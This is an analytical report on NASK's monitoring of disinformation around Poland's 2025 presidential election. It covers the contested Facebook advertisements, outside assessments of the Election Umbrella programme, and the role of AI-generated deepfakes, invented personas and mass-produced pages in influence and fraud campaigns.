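Accounts also differ on how the advertisements ended. TVP Info's *Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa (NASK) ostrzega przed nasileniem dezinformacji* (2025) credited NASK's intervention with getting Meta to block them. Meta told the OSCE observers that it had not blocked the pages or the advertisements, because they broke neither its rules nor Polish law. The government's later report supports Meta on this point, concluding that whoever was paying for the advertisements most likely switched them off after NASK's announcement or let them expire.

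### Was NASK late, and did it favour Trzaskowski?

Opposition politicians complained that NASK had taken weeks to look into advertisements helping the government's candidate. On 26 May, Law and Justice filed complaints with the electoral commission and the prosecutors, alleging illegal foreign funding of Trzaskowski's campaign. In October, the MP Maciej Małecki asked in a formal parliamentary question whether NASK already knew, when it wrote of a provocation, that the advertisements were genuine campaigning for Trzaskowski and against Nawrocki. The ministry replied six months later in a letter from a secretary of state (Olszewski, 2026).

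Personal and political connections added to the suspicion. Jakub Kocjan, the president of Akcja Demokracja, had until recently been an assistant to a Civic Platform MP, and Trzaskowski had given him an award in 2020. Notes from Poland's *Polish NGO implicated in alleged illegal election ads favouring frontrunner Trzaskowski* (2025) reported that, about a week before the scandal, Kocjan appeared in a photograph from a NASK event on safe elections that Gawkowski also attended. NASK's supervisors were not neutral either, since 24 of the government's 27 ministers publicly supported Trzaskowski before the run-off.

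In NASK's defence, the government says that it identified the advertising campaign in the second week of May and told the security services and Meta without delay. By then the advertisements had been running for more than three weeks, and spending on them had jumped between 27 April and 3 May, which anyone could look up in Facebook's ad library. This was slow for a centre whose task was to watch the election campaign, and ODIHR also criticised the delay.

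The talk of a provocation is the best evidence for bias, because it made Trzaskowski a possible victim of advertisements that praised him. NASK published nothing to support the idea, and the government's later report does not repeat it. But NASK could have kept quiet if it wanted to protect Trzaskowski, and it instead drew national attention to the advertisements four days before the vote and gave its material to ABW. The photograph shows that Kocjan attended a meeting to which NASK invited people from many organisations, but it does not show that anyone there discussed the advertisements. The evidence better supports the complaint that NASK acted late and communicated poorly than the charge that it deliberately favoured Trzaskowski.

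On 19 May, five pages began running advertisements against Trzaskowski, and Facebook disabled them within hours. According to Meta's library, they had broken its advertising standards or lacked the required statement of who had paid. The comparison with these advertisements concerns Meta more than NASK, although it might seem to help the opposition.

The government's list of operations omits a more troubling case. Between 25 April and 30 May, a page called Wybierzmy Przyszłość ("Let's Choose the Future") spent a million złoty on liberal-themed advertisements, about twice what the two pages in operation G spent. Many people took the advertisements as support for Trzaskowski. A civil society organisation with foreign funding paid for them. The centre may have treated this case differently because the message was less direct and the payer was known, but the government doesn't discuss it.

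The criminal investigation, which concerns money laundering, began on 9 June 2025 using information from NASK that ABW then supplemented. According to a written reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, prosecutors suspect that at least 400,000 złoty spent on making and distributing the videos may have come from a crime. The choice of offence makes sense because election law sets no penalty for outsiders who campaign illegally, even if they use foreign money.

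A year later the case was still open. Prosecutors in Kraków had questioned Trzaskowski and members of his staff, and the investigation had no end in sight, according to *Prokuratura przesłuchała Trzaskowskiego i członków jego sztabu. Końca śledztwa nie widać* (2026), published by Niezalezna.pl, a right-wing outlet hostile to him. Being questioned does not in itself make him or his staff suspects.

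### Did the Election Umbrella work?

The government considers the programme a success. It points to the interference it detected, the calm voting, the relatively low number of incidents, and a turnout of 71.63 per cent, the highest in a presidential election since 1990.

High turnout is weak evidence that the Election Umbrella worked. Turnout was higher in the 2023 parliamentary election, when there was no Election Umbrella. A close, bitter contest and a false story that makes people angry can both raise turnout. The government also treats both the many cases it detected and the low number of incidents as proof of success, so it is unclear what result would have counted as failure.

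NASK's findings on cybersecurity are better supported. It reports that no attack affected the voting. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) tried to overload party websites on 16 and 18 May, but no presidential candidate was using any of the known targets, and some were left over from the 2023 campaign. DFRLab's *Election report*, a summary of the FIMI-ISAC assessment, also reports that proactive measures contained the cyber threats.

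Outside assessments of the response to disinformation were less favourable. The OSCE observers acknowledged that the authorities had acted against many attempts at interference, and found the voting professional and calm at the limited number of polling stations they visited. But they thought that institutions coordinated poorly and told the public too little, too late. They called the handling of the Facebook advertisements "delayed, inconsistent, and non-transparent". Poland appointed its Digital Services Coordinator only five days before the first round, with a purely technical mandate. Platforms were also inconsistent, and X left unaddressed at least 95 per cent of the items NASK flagged over each voting weekend.

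Nazari and colleagues drew on the work of 28 organisations, which issued 20 alerts during the campaign. They concluded that foreign operations seemed to have had limited impact, mainly because of the public's resilience, civil society's response, and the lack of sophistication in some of the operations. If they are right, much of this good outcome would have happened without NASK. Their conclusion is cautious, though, and no one has measured how many votes these operations changed. They also found that Polish politicians, especially far-right and conservative nationalist ones, used some of the same methods, including invented personas and false information about voting procedures.

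After election day, voters and others sent the Supreme Court more than 54,000 challenges to the result. The court dismissed 53,558 without further action, ordered recounts at 13 polling stations and upheld 21 complaints, but thought none of the 21 could have changed the outcome. It confirmed Nawrocki's victory on 1 July, though the legitimacy of the chamber that made the ruling was disputed.

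## What part does AI-generated content play in the campaigns NASK tracks?

The Disinformation Analysis Centre has found AI-generated or AI-altered material in four operations from the 2025 campaign (B, C, D and F), as well as in fraudulent advertisements, anti-EU videos and campaigns about the war in Ukraine. Their creators used AI to make real people appear to say things they hadn't said, alter photographs, fill hundreds of pages with text and pictures, or create people who don't exist.

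AI-generated content that impersonates a real person is easier to stop than content showing an invented one. A president can deny giving a speech, and platforms remove impersonation more readily than other content, but an invented soldier has no real counterpart who can complain.

### Deepfakes of real people

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. During the 2025 campaign, people posted AI-generated videos that ridiculed or discredited candidates. According to Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, Meta neither removed nor labelled such videos, and X rejected reports of deepfakes of Rafał Trzaskowski. X's rules ban manipulated media that could cause widespread confusion about public matters, but allow the company to take no action when it can't reliably tell whether an item is misleading. Some of these videos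 may have been satire that viewers easily recognised. It is hard to judge whether the platforms were wrong to leave them up without knowing what the candidates appeared to say.

Many of the deepfakes the centre describes in detail were meant to make money. Before the election, fraudsters used politicians' faces to advertise fake investments. CSIRT NASK put the websites on CERT Polska's warning list, notified the companies hosting them, and passed social media advertisements to the centre.

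In the last quarter of 2025, advertisements on YouTube showed fake versions of President Karol Nawrocki and the journalist Bogdan Rymanowski promoting a nonexistent "national income support programme". People who reported the advertisements often could not supply their addresses, so they sent links to the videos the advertisements had interrupted or to YouTube's home page. The analysts eventually found a direct link to one advertisement, which YouTube removed. They found no similar ones still running.

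A more elaborate scheme on Facebook used the faces of well-known doctors. A fake television journalist announced a scandal, then a fake doctor accused the medical profession of conspiring with drug companies and recommended a miracle cure. The advertisements linked to a page, sometimes designed to look like a national news site, where a time-limited offer pressed visitors to enter their personal data. Facebook blocked the advertisements that the centre reported. But advertisers can upload several versions of one advertisement, so someone searching Facebook's public ad library may find only a harmless picture of a sunset.

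Two political deepfakes appeared after drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9–10 September 2025. In one, the activist Natalia Panchenko seemed to insult Poles who blamed Ukraine for the incident and to threaten that Russia would destroy Poland. TikTok quickly removed it. In the other, the Russian reporter Nikolai Dolgachev claimed in Polish that NATO troops were occupying Poland and that Russia was not responsible for the drones. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues think AI probably produced the Polish speech, but they don't establish whether his words were invented or translated from a real statement. If it was a translation, AI mainly made it easier to bring Russian propaganda to a Polish audience. Facebook and Instagram labelled the video as false. According to the report's text, TikTok removed it, but a caption in the same report marks the centre's request as rejected.

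In a campaign about an invented Polish–Czech border dispute, the operators set up fake profiles of the Czech ambassador to Poland and a Polish deputy foreign minister, then posted AI-generated material in their names. They built the story around a real border adjustment in 1958. A paid Facebook advertisement for a fictitious demonstration ran for several days and drew hundreds of reactions. According to Polskie Radio, NASK found that the methods resembled those of earlier Russian-linked operations but did not establish who was responsible.

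### Altered photographs and video

The government attributes operation B to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company. According to gov.pl, the operation aimed to turn public opinion against Ukraine, weaken Western support for it and attack EU institutions. The operators combined AI-altered video, bots, and websites and profiles posing as Ukrainian institutions to target people in Poland, Ukraine, other European countries and the United States. The centre had been detecting the operation since late 2024, and its reports led to the removal of more than 400 accounts in about six months. Polish candidates were only a small part of the material, so the campaign was mainly about the war, though it also touched on the election.

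Operation C targeted one presidential candidate, whom the government doesn't name, and Ukrainian organisations in Poland. The centre found nine internet domains with AI-altered photographs from the candidate's official website. Someone also emailed city authorities asking for permission to hold rallies at which the Ukrainian minority would supposedly support the candidate. The intended message was that the candidate put Ukraine's interests above Poland's.

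The emails may have mattered as much as the pictures, because a journalist who called a city office to check the story could have learned that it had received a request for a rally. The centre reported the nine domains, but the government doesn't say whether they went offline or who ran them.

### Pages and articles in bulk

In operation D, the centre found a network of more than 220 Facebook pages made with AI. They published "AI slop" (low-quality, mass-produced content), much of it religious, which may have been meant to attract older users. The pages had links to websites whose administrators included people in Armenia and Morocco. The analysts think the operators were most likely building an audience to use later or sell. The centre reported the pages several times but got no response.

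Operation D is therefore a possible tool for election interference rather than a clear case of it. A network that has spent months posting religious pictures could suddenly start supporting a candidate, but the government gives no evidence that this one did. It is also hard to tell from the administrators' locations who might eventually buy the pages.

Operation F was more openly political. Its operators used comments on Facebook posts to link to an outside website, where AI-made articles claimed that candidates had ties to Russian oligarchs, that the voting date had changed, or that someone had tried to kill a candidate. The centre reported the comments and tried to have the website blocked. gov.pl does not record whether the website was blocked or how many people read the articles.

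The same kind of mass production appeared on YouTube after the election. In September 2025, the centre reported a group of channels that published large numbers of AI-made videos about politics and history, most of which described events that never happened. Google blocked some of the channels, but many stayed up and new ones appeared. The centre suspects that many of the channels belong to an organised network because they publish often and regularly. That is weak evidence, since one person with AI tools can now keep up such a schedule, and sensational videos can earn money without a political sponsor.

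### People who do not exist

During the presidential campaign, some users posted AI-generated pictures of a candidate's supposed voters to suggest that a particular social group supported that candidate. Meta left these up too. Such a picture doesn't impersonate anyone and may not contain any false statements.

In December 2025, the TikTok account Prawilne_Polki (roughly "Proper Polish Women") used invented young women to argue for leaving the EU. The videos, aimed mainly at people aged 15 to 30, appealed to patriotism and tradition. The centre identified 11 similar accounts: six on TikTok, four on X and one on Facebook. TikTok blocked all six of its accounts, while the other five remained active during the period the centre reviewed.

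This is one of the few cases with figures on reach. Euronews reported that Radek Karbowski, an independent web developer, calculated that the profile had 200,000 impressions and nearly 20,000 likes in two weeks. About one like for every ten impressions is a high rate, which can lead TikTok's algorithm to recommend a video more widely. But likes don't show how many people changed their minds about the EU, and the account appeared half a year after the presidential election.

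The evidence of a Russian origin is thin. Jarosław Urbaniak, a Civic Platform MP, pointed out that "prawilne" resembles a Russian word for "proper". But the word is also Polish prison slang for a respected prisoner or someone who follows the rules, so a Polish author could easily have chosen it. The channel dated from May 2023 and had previously used another name, probably under an English-speaking owner, which suggests that the operators took over or bought an existing account. UNN's *Poland demands investigation into TikTok disinformation calling for EU exit* quotes a Polish letter that called the videos a threat to public order and democratic processes, and said TikTok was failing in its duties as a very large platform.

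In July 2026, videos styled as interviews showed AI-generated Polish soldiers criticising the EU and the Polish government, bringing up the wartime massacres of Poles in Volhynia, and blaming Ukrainian refugees for crime. The videos spread on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation issued a warning, and NASK found signs of a possible Russian link, according to Polskie Radio's *AI-generated videos of fake ‘Polish soldiers’ bashing Ukraine spark disinformation alarm* (2026).

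### Overload and Undercut

The two Russian campaigns that dominate the centre's statistics, Overload and Undercut, depend heavily on bots, which are accounts that software runs automatically. Bots can repost ordinary text or genuine photographs as easily as AI-generated material, so the number of bots doesn't show how much AI-generated content a campaign used. In their account of the two operations, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues describe bot networks and false posts but do not say that AI made the material.

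Overload's operators produce false stories partly to make institutions spend time checking them, which draws attention away from other hostile activity. Undercut is meant to discredit Ukraine and the aid it receives. Its aims closely match those of operation B, so the two may overlap, though the government doesn't use the name Undercut. In the third quarter of 2025, accounts from Overload and Undercut spread false claims about the election in Moldova and presented aid to Ukraine as harmful to Poland.

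The centre says both campaigns became more active in the second half of 2025, but its own totals don't show this growth. Platforms moderated 16,302 reported items in the second quarter, mostly suspended accounts, and 15,241 in the next two quarters combined. Reports also fell, from 22,642 in the second quarter to 14,005 in the third and 7,498 in the fourth. The centre may have other evidence of rising activity, such as more posts per account, but the big wave of bot reports came in the spring, when it uncovered operation A, which closely resembles Overload.

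### False details about real events

On 1 December 2026, NASK published a summary of five cases from that year in which Russian hybrid activity exploited security incidents to manipulate information. Hybrid activity combines methods such as sabotage, cyberattacks and propaganda. NASK grouped the cases by their use of real incidents, not by whether they involved AI.

An earlier case shows that AI can play a part without producing a fake image. On 16 November 2025, saboteurs damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, and the authorities blamed two Ukrainian citizens who had allegedly worked with Russian intelligence. Some social media users then cited supposed "AI analyses" of photographs to argue that there had been no explosion and that a rail had simply cracked. They treated the AI output as expert opinion, although a photograph may not contain enough information to settle the question.

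Ordinary users caused a similar problem after the tragic events of 7 November 2026 in Kraków and Ostrowiec Świętokrzyski. NASK reported that they used AI tools on a massive scale to "edit" photographs and video stills of the events, spreading details absent from the originals. Users can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If someone asks an AI tool to sharpen a blurred face, the tool may generate a plausible face that the camera never recorded. NASK attributed the edits to internet users, not to a foreign campaign.

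Reports of pumas in Polish forests, which spread in July and August 2026, also mixed real and false material. NASK's later article accepts that there was a real puma but says there were also false clues. *Dezinformacja dotycząca dużych drapieżników*, a NASK presentation by Lipka and Ołowski on disinformation about large predators, lists AI-made material alongside unverified reports of attacks and genuine footage in a misleading context. Someone can frighten people about predators without AI by putting a new caption on an old video.

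### How much AI content is there, and does it work?

NASK's main reports on 2025 give no consistent count of AI-made items. The centre's platform statistics sort reports by type of breach and have no category for AI, so readers can't work out a total from them. A deepfake advertisement can count as both disinformation and impersonation, while an AI-generated article may count only as false information. The government site gov.pl lists AI-generated material among the main kinds of valid election reports but gives no number.

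Figures for individual cases don't measure how large a part AI-generated content plays. Operation B had more than 400 accounts, operation C had nine domains, and operation D had over 220 pages. These are different units, so they can't be meaningfully added together, and an account in operation B may never have posted anything made with AI.

There is even less evidence about the effect of AI-generated content. NASK's case descriptions rarely include how many people saw an item, and they don't measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs or vote. Outside research offers only a partial check. *Disinfo landscape in Poland* (Zadroga, 2025) surveyed Polish disinformation for the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, but a NASK team reviewed the text. Nazari and colleagues concluded that foreign operations had limited impact, which is consistent with the absence of any known case in which a deepfake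 changed the campaign. But their conclusion is about whole operations, so it can't show how much AI added to them.

### Automated detection

Counting AI-generated material accurately would require a way to recognise it reliably. The centre's procedure, as Kaczmarczyk and colleagues describe it, depends largely on people. NASK also has a separate audiovisual analysis department in its AI security research centre, where Ołowski works.

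The government lists the limits of automatic disinformation detection among the main challenges of the Election Umbrella, but its summary includes no error rates. Software may recognise that a voice is AI-generated, but this doesn't establish whether the statement is false or illegal. During electoral silence in 2025, for example, supporters on X used AI-generated graphics to promote candidates indirectly. The possible offence was campaigning during the silence, so hand-drawn graphics would have raised the same question.

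The centre nevertheless wants platforms to automate more. It criticises Meta and TikTok for lacking effective ways to detect deepfakes, and suggests that an automated system could label and block AI material on YouTube. Labelling is easier to defend than blocking, because a mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken removal. Blocking all AI-made material would also remove satire, art and teaching material, some of which TikTok's rules expressly allow even when it shows a public figure.

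Human moderators have limits too. X had only one moderator fluent in Polish, according to its October 2025 transparency report, which Kaczmarczyk and colleagues cite. Edited photographs like those from Kraków are hard to judge in any language because most of the picture may be genuine and only a face or an object fake. A moderator needs the original image to find the added detail.
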